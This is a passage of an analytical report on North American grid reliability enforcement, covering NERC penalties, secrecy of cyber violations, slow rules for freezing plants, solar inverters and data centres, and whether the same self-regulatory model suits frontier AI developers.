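Orange and Rockland Utilities paid a penalty for violating the standard on facility ratings. A rating is the most power a line or transformer can safely carry. According to Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*, one fault was that the company had no formal process for training its engineers in its own rating method. The Regional Entity for the north-east found no relevant earlier violations. It credited the company for cooperating and admitting the violations, and noted that the company had reported them itself.

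A company's history can also raise its penalty. In another notice that Certrec reproduces, SERC, the Regional Entity for the south-east, increased a company's penalty because the changes the company had made after an earlier violation failed to catch the new one. SERC gave the company credit for cooperation but treated its internal compliance programme as a neutral factor.

The penalties in Certrec's *Associated Electric Cooperative, Inc. (AECI) Ordered to Pay $42,000* range from $32,000 for a generating company that broke relay maintenance rules to $4.4 million for PacifiCorp, a western utility that settled with FERC over facility ratings. Most are a small fraction of the statutory maximum.

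Companies almost always settle. First and Faugust count 1,025 violations that NERC published in spreadsheet notices between 2011 and 2020, only 44 of them without a settlement agreement. FERC has conducted a full, fresh review of the evidence in only one case, where it upheld a $52,000 penalty. Fighting a fine of that size could easily cost more than paying it, and the company will have to deal with the same regional staff for years afterwards. As a result, few formal rulings exist on what the standards mean, such as whether malware in a recycle bin is reportable.

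### Penalties for missing reports

Penalties for late or missing event reports are hard to find. The best-known cases concern ratings, relays, cyber security or grid operation. The closest examples are the four companies whose unreported malware FERC's auditors discovered, and FERC did not name them. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* describes the 2025 audits as non-public, and the public report that followed gives only general lessons and areas of risk.

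How staff judge risk probably explains some of this. Suppose the company in the earlier example, whose transformer fire cut off 350 megawatts, sends its notification ten hours late. The grid operator already knew about the fire and customers had their power back before the report was due, so the delay endangered nobody. Staff would most likely record a compliance exception. The same reasoning works badly for an unreported cyber attack, because the danger is to other companies that never received the warning, and nobody may ever find out whether one of them was harmed as a result.

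The deterrent that seemed to make companies file reports in 2007 may have had little to do with actual fines. Companies also dislike investigations, extra audits and having to explain themselves to a regulator.

### When every violation needed a case file

In 2006 some companies asked FERC to require prompt reporting only for violations with a material effect on reliability. FERC refused because it thought that calling some violations less significant would send the wrong signal, and that the distinction was "ultimately subjective". NERC therefore had to report every violation to FERC, and the Regional Entities audited every company of a given type against the same standards, whatever its size or importance.

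In 2008, FERC increased the work involved in issuing penalties. It had planned to receive settlements for information only, but decided to review them as closely as contested penalties. It also told NERC that the first 37 penalty notices left "substantial room for improvement". Future notices would have to give the violation's length in days, the facts behind each penalty factor, and evidence that the company had fixed the problem.

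First and Faugust describe the paperwork for a violation that posed minimal risk and carried no fine. NERC filed the settlement agreement, a separate document that restated its terms, the original self-report or audit report, a formal plan for fixing the fault, and certificates showing that the company had carried out the plan. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008. By 2009 the backlog was large enough to take staff away from current cases.

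That October, NERC asked FERC to close 564 old violations by 140 companies in a single filing. It proposed no payment for 541 of them. Penalties for the other 23 totaled $91,000, an average of about $4,000. Preparing the files must have cost many times more than the fines.

FERC accepted the filing and changed its approach. It said an excessive backlog could undermine the aims of the 2005 law, and that the record in each case should match the seriousness of the violation. In 2010 it encouraged NERC to handle small violations more like parking or speeding tickets. But it also warned that companies needed enough documentation for an auditor to check that they had complied. That is why the paperwork remained, since an auditor who arrives two years after a relay test can only look at the record of it.

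### Four attempts to reduce the paperwork

The industry complained that compliance was taking attention away from the grid. In 2011 a NERC committee drafted 18 recommendations to let companies "focus more on reliability and less on administrative aspects of compliance". Early that year NERC also tried short spreadsheet citations, but it could use them only for violations with low enough risk factors and severity levels, and it stopped using them by August.

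Find, Fix, Track and Report, which NERC introduced the next month, worked better. When a violation posed little risk and the company had already corrected it, NERC recorded it in a line or two of a spreadsheet and imposed no penalty. The first batch contained 117 possible violations. FERC approved the process in March 2012, on condition that NERC publish the spreadsheets, check that companies had fixed their violations, and make the Regional Entities apply the process consistently. FERC later let NERC use it for some moderate-risk violations. FERC refused to drop the rule that a senior company officer must attest to the repair.

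In the same 2012 order, FERC invited NERC to propose retiring requirements that did little for reliability. In 2013 FERC retired 34 of them, including one that required companies to display a notice about appropriate use on login screens. Retiring a rule is a more complete remedy than handling its violations quickly, because companies no longer have to do the work or keep evidence of it.

NERC proposed the broadest changes in 2014. It introduced the compliance exception, which keeps minimal-risk violations out of formal enforcement. Companies with good internal checks could log minor violations instead of reporting each one separately. Regional Entities would decide what to audit and how often based on each company's weaknesses and importance to the grid, instead of auditing every company against the same list.

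FERC approved most of this in 2015. It required a formal review of a company's internal checks before the company could use a log, and told Regional Entities to consider repeat violations before granting another exception.

### What changed in the numbers

The Regional Entities now spend far less effort on each minor case, but their backlog shrank slowly after the 2011 reforms. The average age of an open violation fell from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013, which FERC called a marginal improvement. MRO reports that its inventory of cases has fallen 82% in five years and is down to about a year's worth for the first time since it began work in 2007. RTO Insider reports that the backlog across all the Regional Entities dropped by nearly half in 2025.

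Companies and auditors reported just over 1,200 violations in 2008, and at the pace of early 2025 they would report about 1,700 in a year. This increase is not evidence that the grid became less safe, because NERC has added many rules since 2008, especially cyber rules, and companies may have become better at detecting their own mistakes.

NERC's *ERO Enterprise Enforcement Cause Code User Guide* (2024) has separate codes for companies that did the work but did not document it and for those whose procedures, staff training or planning were at fault. Staff had coded about 1,800 cases by mid-2025. Over 40% of the root causes were either a lack of preventive checks, such as a checklist or a second reviewer, or missing or inadequate procedures within a department. Both are problems with how companies organise work, which suggests that many violations involve more than missing documents.

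Some violations that look clerical are dangerous, most clearly errors in facility ratings. In the earlier example, each of the three lines into a city has a listed capacity of 1,000 megawatts and carries 600. If one fails, the other two carry 900 each, which appears safe. But if a crew once replaced a switch on one line with a smaller one and nobody updated the database, that line might really be able to carry only 800. The system could then not survive the failure of either of the other lines, although the operators' screens would show that it could. The ratings standard has been among the three most-violated standards outside the cyber rules in each of the past five years.

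### What FERC refused to give up

FERC approved the main reforms that simplified the system, but it has also objected to them most consistently. In 2014 it said that the streamlined process had made NERC more efficient but that "it is difficult to gauge" any direct benefit to grid reliability.

NERC wanted to keep compliance exceptions private. It argued that publishing accounts of trivial violations helped nobody and took resources from more important work. FERC rejected this in 2015 because publication educates the industry and lets outsiders check how NERC uses its discretion. NERC asked again in 2017, only for violations from company logs, and FERC refused again. FERC also turned down a proposal to use exceptions for some moderate-risk violations.

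NERC's next proposal, in 2021, would have ended the fixed minimum frequency of audits for reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators, which NERC called arbitrary. FERC worried that companies would be able to discard evidence sooner, so an auditor who came late might find little left to check. NERC also proposed replacing monthly filings of compliance exceptions with occasional samples, which FERC said would "remove from [its] review much of the ERO's enforcement". FERC rejected all of these changes in 2022.

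FERC had some reason to want its own view, because in 2021 it found that NERC had not completed its required audits of the Regional Entities. More recent checks have been favourable. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025) reports that a joint review of the low-risk procedures found no issues. The reviewers were staff of NERC, which runs the programme, and FERC, which approves it. They sampled cases that Regional Entities had already classified, so the review could catch misclassified cases but not violations that had never reached a regulator.

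### What candour earns

Event analysis does not protect a company from enforcement. Auditors may screen the brief reports for violations, as WECC's do, so a company that fully explains its mistake may be reporting its own violation.

The company can reduce the risk by reporting the violation before an auditor notices it. Self-reporting earns credit, as does cooperating afterwards, but the credit's value is hard to judge. Orange and Rockland paid $102,000 after receiving its credits, and an outsider cannot tell what it would have paid without them. For most companies, the chance of a compliance exception, which carries no fine, is probably a more important benefit. A company that clearly broke a rule does best to admit it early. When it is unclear whether a rule was broken, though, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a short, careful event report to a frank one.

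NERC has acknowledged that fear of penalties affects what companies share. In November 2024 it proposed "abeyance periods" for some new standards, during which companies could discuss early problems "without fear of potential noncompliance". It also expected the periods to reduce delays in drafting new standards, because companies that worry about violations tend to hold up that work. WECC has since pointed companies to published guidance on these periods.

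Regulators have also become more open about when they will be lenient. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) tells companies to contact their Regional Entity if a supplier's delay will make them miss a deadline. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) reports that NERC issued guidance on using discretion when solar, wind and battery plants do not meet the design requirements of a new standard on staying connected through disturbances. These are limited safe harbours, because they cover particular standards and leave the decision to enforcement staff. Neither guarantees that a candid event report will have no consequences.

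Many transmission companies also share their mistakes through the North American Transmission Forum, which began within NERC and became independent in 2010. Members exchange accounts of equipment failures and operating errors, send teams of experts to examine one another's practices, and keep the results confidential. The forum resembles the organisation that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, where plant operators review one another's performance in private.

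The separation lets an engineer tell a rival company about a bad relay setting without also telling the body that can fine both of them. However, a small utility outside the forum may own the same relay and not hear about the problem, and researchers can't compare what members tell one another with what they tell NERC. The forum's existence suggests that many companies want a place to talk that is further from enforcement than event analysis is, but it does not show how much they leave out of their official reports.

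### Which companies broke the cyber rules

FERC generally expects NERC to publish violations, but since 2006 it has made an exception where disclosure could endanger grid security. For years, NERC applied this exception by removing the company's name and some details from the cyber cases it published.

The practice of withholding violators' names became controversial in January 2019, when NERC proposed a $10 million penalty against an unnamed company for 127 violations of the cyber standards. Journalists soon identified the company as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, and others had been filing freedom-of-information requests with FERC for the names of violators. They argued that customers, investors and state regulators could not hold a utility accountable for failures they were not allowed to know about.

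Utilities replied that naming a violator would show attackers where to look. This argument is strong while the flaw is still open and weaker once the company has fixed it. Even then, a long list of past failures might suggest to an attacker that the company is badly run.

In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards it had violated and the size of its penalty, while keeping the rest secret. After much of the industry objected, the staffs decided in September 2020 to keep all of this information confidential. NERC stopped publishing even the redacted cases, and FERC now treats each entire filing as confidential. The 2019 proposal seems better, because it would still have withheld the technical details most useful to an attacker.

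The decision removed a large part of the enforcement record from public view. If all of 2025 resembled its first half, those five cyber standards accounted for nearly half of all reported violations. FERC had twice refused to let NERC hide trivial violations, reasoning that publication helps hold enforcers accountable, yet the public now cannot see individual cases in the category where violations are most common.

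### Whether compliance made the grid safer

The counts cover only violations that somebody found and reported. Companies caught 80% of these themselves, but nobody knows how many others went undetected or unreported. A company that defines an attempted cyber attack so narrowly that it never reports one looks more compliant than a company that reports every case.

The records give better evidence that companies fix the violations they report. About 80% of the repairs companies completed over the past five years were done within six months of the company reporting the problem. Fewer than 16% of the moderate and serious cases led to tougher treatment because of the company's earlier violations. But a company can fix every violation and still have a blackout if the rules omit the cause, as they omitted trees before 2003.

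FERC has asked NERC several times for evidence that enforcement improves reliability. In 2015 it asked for data such as how quickly companies detect and correct minor violations, and in 2024 for a full set of measures. In reply, NERC (2025) proposed measures including how many violations the Regional Entities process compared with how many they receive, and how often audits cover that year's priority standards. These measures track the regulators' own work. Testing the effect on the grid would mean checking whether companies with many violations also have more outages and equipment failures. Outsiders cannot do this for the cyber rules while violators' names stay secret, and for the other rules they would need event reports that NERC does not publish.

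## Whether shared lessons changed practice

Following up on official recommendations can show whether companies learn from failures, which measures of the regulators' own work cannot do. Since the rules became binding, regulators have investigated and repeatedly given advice about power plants that freeze, solar farms that cut output when they should keep running, and data centres that suddenly stop drawing power.

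### Power plants that freeze

Many power plants measure pressure and water levels through thin tubes filled with water. If the water in a tube freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the controls may shut the plant down. Owners can prevent this with insulation and electric heating cable, which cost little compared with the plant.

Texas plants failed in a freeze in December 1989. The state's utility regulator recommended better protection but did not require it, and over time many owners let the work lapse. Some of the same plants failed again in the first week of February 2011. About 1.3 million customers had no power at the peak of the outages, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*, and 4.4 million lost it at some point over three days.

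Six months later, FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) advised companies to design plants for the lowest temperatures recorded nearby and to inspect heating cable and insulation before each winter. NERC published a voluntary guideline on winter preparation. Cold weather then disabled 19,500 megawatts of generation in January 2014 and 15,800 in January 2018. After the 2018 event, FERC and NERC staff suggested a binding standard, and NERC began drafting one.

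NERC had not finished when a much worse storm reached Texas and its neighbours in February 2021. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) counted 1,045 generating units that broke down, ran below capacity or failed to start. For more than two days, Texas was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its highest winter demand on record. Grid operators in the region cut off 23,418 megawatts of load, the largest deliberate cut in US history, to keep the rest of the system running. Some of those cuts took power from natural gas facilities that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse.

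More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. S&P Global (2021) reported estimated costs to the Texas economy of $80 billion to $130 billion.

The investigators found that about four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures within the plants' stated design limits. FERC chairman Rich Glick said in a statement that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on". That was a little too sweeping, since NERC had written its guideline, but nobody had to follow it. Several of the inquiry's 28 recommendations repeated the 2011 advice, such as protecting the parts most likely to freeze, but this time the investigators wanted binding standards to require it.

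FERC approved the first cold-weather standard in August 2021, and companies had until April 2023 to comply. The standard required plant owners to have a winter plan that covered freeze protection, but not to show that a plant could run at any particular temperature. The next major winter storm arrived on 21 December 2022, about three months before the deadline. Operators in the south-east cut off 5,400 megawatts of demand, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, ordered rolling outages for the first time in its history. As in Texas, most of the plants that froze did so above the minimum temperature their owners had listed.

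A second standard, EOP-012, requires plant owners to use weather records to calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site, one that the site falls below for only about four hours in an average winter. If a plant cannot run at that temperature, its owner needs a plan to correct the problem, unless the owner declares a constraint that prevents the work.

FERC approved the first version in February 2023 but objected that the exemption let each owner decide what counted as a technical, commercial or operational constraint. Companies had used similar freedom to define attempted cyber attacks so that they never had to report one. NERC tightened the wording, and a revised standard took effect in October 2024, more than 13 years after the 2011 outages. FERC approved a third version, with stricter limits on exemptions, in September 2025.

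NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), its yearly review of the grid's performance, compares five winter storms:

| Storm | Most units lost in one day | Average outage per unit (hours) | Load deliberately cut (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | 746 | 81 | Under 300 |
| January 2018 | 256 | 131 | 0 |
| February 2021 | 502 | 554 | 23,418 |
| December 2022 | 666 | 205 | 5,400 |
| January 2024 | 305 | 263 | 0 |

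NERC considered the January 2024 weather similar enough to that of 2014 and 2022 for some comparison, and concluded that plants had improved. Fewer units failed, the failures were more spread out, and gas production fell less. The outages lasted longer than in either earlier storm, though the cold also lasted longer.

EOP-012, the rule on running at extreme temperatures, cannot explain the good result in January 2024, because it took effect nine months later. The planning rule may have helped, as may the alerts and site visits that followed the 2021 disaster. The first winter with EOP-012 in force also went fairly well. The American Public Power Association reports that conventional plants did better in the hardest winter week of 2025, which NERC attributed partly to weatherisation. But in March 2026 testimony to Congress, NERC's president, Robb (2026), cited Winter Storm Fern among the grid's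 recent failures and close calls.

### Solar farms that stop when they should keep running

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared each one within a fraction of a second. During one short circuit, solar farms with no electrical faults of their own cut their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts.

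Most of the loss came from a measuring error. A short circuit briefly distorts the wave of alternating current. One manufacturer's inverters were set to shut down immediately if the frequency fell below 57 hertz, and they misread the distortion as such a drop. The real frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz. Other inverters stopped feeding the grid because they were set to do so when the voltage dipped.

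In June 2017 NERC alerted the industry to the problem, and the manufacturer changed the inverters' settings so that they would wait before acting on a frequency reading. That October another California wildfire caused the loss of about 900 megawatts of solar output, and investigators found no inverter that had repeated the frequency error. This is the clearest case here of a shared lesson that changed practice. The fix was an inexpensive software setting that one manufacturer could supply.

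The response to low voltage remained, however, and the second fire also showed that some inverters shut down when the voltage briefly spiked. NERC issued another alert in 2018. Similar losses followed in California, Texas and Utah, including a 2022 loss near Odessa that was more than twice the size of the Blue Cut loss. NERC wrote in 2025 that some of these plants were still reducing output unexpectedly after disturbances.

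Advice about one setting at a time was not enough, because inverters have many settings and manufacturers choose them differently. A performance rule requires a plant to stay connected through voltage dips of a given depth and length, whatever its settings. PJM's members had approved guidelines of this kind in 2019, but they were voluntary.

NERC also had no authority over many of the plants, because its registration thresholds were designed for large power stations and left out smaller solar farms. In 2022, FERC told NERC to close that gap. According to JD Supra's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition*, NERC then proposed applying more of its existing standards to certain solar and wind owners from 15 May 2026.

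In October 2023 FERC issued Order No. 901, which required standards for inverter-based plants in three batches over three years. The first batch included the performance rule, which FERC approved in July 2025. NERC filed the five standards in the second batch on 4 November 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The last batch, on planning, was due on 4 November 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Texas RE (2026) reported that a related project on detailed computer models of these plants was on hold in late summer 2026.

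### Data centres that drop off the grid

Data centres protect their computers with batteries and backup generators. When the grid's voltage dips, switches move the building onto its own supply within milliseconds. One building doing this does not harm the grid.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Utilities set lines to reconnect automatically after a short circuit because the cause is often gone within a second. This time the cause remained, and equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, with some of the attempts simultaneous. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, each time for no more than 66 milliseconds.

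Many data centres had controls that counted voltage dips and, after three within a minute, moved the building to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 connection points that lost between 2 and 85 megawatts each, so no single site would have attracted much notice.

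The sudden drop in demand raised the frequency and voltage. Operators brought the voltage down, and the frequency settled after four minutes. Only the lightning arrester had malfunctioned. The utility's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counting rule each made sense alone, but nobody had checked how they would work together.

NERC published its review on 8 January 2025, six months after the event. It advised grid companies to study how much load a single fault could remove, to consider data centres when setting reconnection sequences, and to agree on how quickly the centres may reconnect. It left open whether to register data centres as companies bound by its standards. On 17 February, another fault in the same area removed about 1,500 megawatts of load by PJM's count. Utility Dive reports NERC's figure as 1,800.

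NERC issued a level 2 alert later that year, and companies had until 28 January 2026 to answer (Certrec, *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*). NERC found from the answers that "many entities" had no specific procedures for these loads (Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*). NERC decided it needed binding rules, and a drafting team started work in March 2026.

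The level 3 alert followed in May to cover the time until the rules were ready, according to a NERC (2026) memo. In it, NERC asked grid companies, but did not require them, to collect data on each site's backup equipment, protection settings and disconnection voltage (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Marshall that better communication in Virginia had "greatly reduced" such events and in some instances perhaps eliminated them.

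On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year. NERC had already planned to file them by then, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

Six days later, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their own generators. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM recorded a net fall of nearly 3,800 megawatts, about 4% of its load and the largest such event in its history. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

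POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, argues that this event repeated the 2024 failure. In both years, the customers' own protection systems disconnected the load. But PJM describes a single fault in 2026, not a series, so following NERC's advice about reconnection sequences would probably have made little difference. NERC's broader advice to find out beforehand how data centres react to a fault was more relevant. Savalia also asks utilities to publish their reconnection sequences so that data centres can design for them.

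The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's draft registration criteria in the spring had set lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The three new standards in the August draft covered connection studies and modelling data, communication during operation, and the coordination of protective equipment (NERC 2026). NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2 December), but it still needs FERC's approval.

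These first standards will not specify how deep a voltage dip a data centre must withstand. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement in 2027. Without waiting for NERC, PJM (2026) asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own requirements from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM believes its requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had been following them. Texas already has such a rule, in effect since 1 August 2026.

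### From first event to binding rule

| Problem | First event followed here | First official report | FERC approved a binding rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing power plants | February 2011 | August 2011 | August 2021 (winter plans); February 2023 (running in extreme cold) | 10½ years; 12 years |
| Solar and wind farms that cut output | August 2016 | June 2017 | July 2025 (staying connected) | Nearly 9 years |
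| Data centres that disconnect | July 2024 | January 2025 | Not yet; NERC filed in November 2026 | 2 years 5 months so far |

The starting dates are partly a choice. Counting from the Texas freeze of 1989 would add 21 years to the first row. NERC's May 2026 alert cited data centre events going back to 2022, and counting from then would roughly double the time in the last row.

The long delays came from the years in which companies had only voluntary advice, and then from the time needed to draft, ballot, approve and comply with rules. Lack of knowledge was not the main cause. An official report described each problem within ten months of the event, and NERC was already writing rules when the 2021 storm struck and when the largest data centre event occurred.

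Whether owners act on a lesson seems to depend a great deal on the kind of fix it requires. Owners of solar farms accepted the 2017 software change quickly, but freeze protection needs maintenance every year, and an owner who skips it may have no trouble until the next extreme winter. Data centres face a similar choice. Savalia says that riding through a fault means letting the disturbance reach further into the building, and that some older equipment cannot ride through. The data centre would bear the burden, while most of the benefit would go to other users of the grid.

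Data centre rules have moved much faster than the solar rules. NERC may have learned from its experience with inverters, and the rapid growth of data centres has made the problem hard to ignore. In October 2025, the US energy secretary also pressed FERC to act on large loads. But the rules have moved faster partly because NERC divided the work and postponed the requirement to stay connected, which took nine years for solar.

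### Whether the grid became more reliable

In a 2009 study of NERC's blackout records from 1984 to 2006, Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent. The binding rules did not start until 2007, so this finding is only a baseline for judging them.

They also confirmed that blackout sizes follow a power law, in which frequency falls by a constant proportion each time the size doubles. Very large blackouts are therefore rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. A few of them account for much of the total damage, and a single storm can dominate the statistics for a decade.

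The largest blackouts are too rare to show whether the grid has become safer. By a rough count, three North American blackouts cut off 20,000 megawatts or more between November 1965 and June 2007, those of 1965, 1996 and 2003, or about one every 14 years. In the 19½ years since then there has been one, in February 2021. If the underlying rate had not changed, the expected number would be about 1.4, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about 59%.

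The type of failure is slightly more informative. FirstEnergy's operators did not cut off customers in time in 2003, while Texas operators did in 2021 and prevented a collapse of the whole system. Binding rules have not ended cascades, as one in September 2011 cut off about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Mexico. But no cascade since 2003 has come close to the size of that year's.

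NERC's own figures cover many more events. It counts the hours each year in which operators deliberately cut off customers to protect the grid. There were 22.4 hours in 2020, 70.5 in 2021, 56.5 in 2022, none in 2023 and 0.4 in 2024. The Texas storm accounts for all of the 2021 total and the December storm for nearly two-thirds of the 2022 total, so the decline may mean only that 2023 and 2024 had no comparable emergency.

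NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages have become shorter and less severe. After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, companies restored the transmission system in 7.6 days, about half the average for earlier Category 4 hurricanes.

Generation has become less reliable by one measure. Breakdowns kept conventional plants out of service 9.2% of the time in 2025, weighted by size, compared with a usual 7% to 8%. NERC blames old coal plants and gas plants that must now start and stop more often than their designers intended. It also counted two losses of data centre load above 1,000 megawatts that year.

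NERC writes and enforces the standards and publishes these statistics, and some of the event data come from voluntary reports. Its annual review usually compares only the latest five years, all well after the standards became mandatory in 2007, so it can show a recent trend but not the effect of that change.

Differences in weather make it hard to tell whether a rule improved the grid's performance. The January 2024 storm covered a slightly smaller area than the December 2022 storm, and temperatures fell less suddenly. NERC recommended more study of the weather before drawing firmer comparisons.

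Grid technology has also changed over this period. Batteries now correct frequency faster than most older plants can, while solar farms and data centres have introduced failures that the rule writers of 2007 had no reason to expect. Even if a rule prevented every old kind of failure, the total number might stay the same because new kinds had replaced them.

Power companies also had other reasons to prepare for the cold. Texas passed a law in 2021 requiring plants to protect against extreme weather. PJM charged generators more than $1 billion for failing to deliver power in December 2022. Either the law or the charges could have improved winter performance without NERC's standards, and both applied to many of the companies those standards cover.

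Better reporting can also make reliability look worse, as Fisher and colleagues found in the older blackout data. And there is no similar grid without the rules for comparison.

Data centres in Texas and Virginia may soon allow a partial comparison. In August 2026, Texas began requiring its data centres to stay connected through voltage dips, months before any such rule could apply in Virginia. If sudden disconnections fall in Texas but continue in Virginia, while data centres grow at similar rates in both states, that would be better evidence of the rule's effect than a national trend. It would not settle the matter, because the two grids differ in size and in the equipment their data centres use.

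## Arguments over letting the industry write its own rules

NERC took nearly nine years to turn the lesson of the first big loss of solar generation into a binding rule, and longer to do the same for power plants that freeze. Some legal scholars blame its structure, in which the companies that must follow the standards help draft them and vote on them. Other writers want Congress to create much the same structure for frontier AI developers.

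### A proposal to copy the grid

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, proposed in a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that an industry body write and enforce standards for AI developers. A technically competent federal agency would oversee that body, as FERC oversees NERC. Covino objected to US plans that put duties on the banks and hospitals that use AI but not on the companies that build it, which he compared to regulating drivers but not carmakers.

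He argued in part that the industry would use its own knowledge to write the standards, and the government could concentrate on oversight and identifying risks.

The other part of Covino's argument was political. California's SB 1047 originally proposed a new state division to write and enforce standards for AI developers. The AI industry opposed it, legislators changed it drastically, and the governor vetoed the amended bill. Republicans sponsored a bill for a non-government body to write cyber security standards for water utilities, and the water industry supported it. Covino admitted that technology giants would prefer the status quo and have far more influence over legislators than small water utilities do. But he thought the giants might eventually see self-regulation as the lesser evil.

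Covino suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that leading developers founded in 2023. The comparison with the grid is weakest here, because NERC was 37 years old when Congress passed the 2005 law, and grid companies were already following most of its standards. Covino acknowledged that the grid's arrangement had taken decades to evolve, but thought the stakes in AI were too high to wait for a perfect solution.

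### Whether self-regulation still suits the grid

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a 2024 law review article by law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, is the most thorough criticism of NERC. It draws on scholarship about when self-regulation works. The main conditions are that the industry has technical expertise, that companies have reasons to police themselves fairly, and that the industry's goals match the government's.

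The grid once met these conditions fairly well, at least in theory. Monopoly utilities could profit from spending on reliability and had reason to watch their neighbours, and regulators knew whom to blame for blackouts. Competition has weakened all of this since the 1990s. Macey and colleagues admit that accountability may never have been so clear, and that the industry gave this account while lobbying for a private regulator.

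In *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability*, Klass, Macey and colleagues regard expertise as the best remaining argument for NERC, but they think its members know much less about a grid that runs on wind, solar and batteries than about large conventional power plants. They add that large established companies dominate the membership, which chooses NERC's board and votes on its standards, and they think the resulting rules favour those companies.

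Some of the critics' evidence is weak. They cite a rise in major grid disruptions from fewer than two dozen in 2000 to more than 180 in 2020, but part of the increase probably reflects better reporting, because reports to the Department of Energy jumped in 2007, when NERC's reporting rule became mandatory. They also blame failures in the natural gas system for much of the harm in the winter storms of 2021 and 2022. No regulator has authority over the reliability of gas deliveries to power plants, so a government agency with NERC's powers would have had the same gap.

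The slow arrival of standards is better evidence for the critics' case, although FERC caused some of the delay. Industry votes are harder to interpret. The new reporting standard for solar losses won 91% of the weighted vote, which could mean that companies agreed with it or that the drafters had already softened it enough to pass.

Frontier AI developers meet the critics' conditions about as badly as today's grid companies do. They have the expertise, but they have always competed with one another, and no regulator guarantees that they can recover the cost of safety work. An incident at one developer doesn't usually stop a rival's models from working. There are also very few frontier developers. If nine of them voted with equal weight on a standard that needed a two-thirds majority, any four could block it, whereas no four utilities could do that in a voting pool that includes hundreds of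 companies and some of their customers.

### The critics' remedies and the reply

Klass and colleagues propose that Congress could replace NERC with a public office of grid reliability, or have FERC write the standards and keep NERC as a technical adviser. At a minimum, they want FERC to be able to modify a proposed standard instead of sending it back. They also want more public representatives on NERC's board and a better balance among the groups that vote.

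The lawyer Mark Thomas, who has argued for a self-regulatory organisation for AI, gives the best reply to the more radical remedies. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concedes that Congress could give a public agency every advantage of an industry body, including high salaries, funding from industry and freedom from slow rulemaking procedures, but argues that it never has. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that. When Congress wants a regulator with industry expertise that can move fast, it creates a self-regulatory organisation.

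Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, also argues that an industry body would be more independent of the White House. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. On the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, Thomas points out that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A formal process with public comment would at least make that influence visible.

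Most of this argument depends on what Congress is likely to do, so it would be much weaker if Congress did create an expert agency with well-paid staff. The independence argument is also limited, because the agency supervising the industry body would still answer to the president.

How fast an industry body can change its rules depends on the procedure Congress gives it. Defenders of industry bodies say they are fast, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contrasts the pace of frontier AI with that of federal rulemaking. But NERC, an industry body, took five years to revise its reporting threshold after the Texas solar disturbances. In finance, minor rule changes take effect as soon as the industry body publishes them, and the government has 60 days to reverse them. Congress could give the same procedure to a public agency, or withhold it from an industry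 body, as it did with NERC.

### The proposals of 2026

Most of the 2026 proposals use finance rather than the grid as their model. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which must join it to trade. Industry fees cover its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

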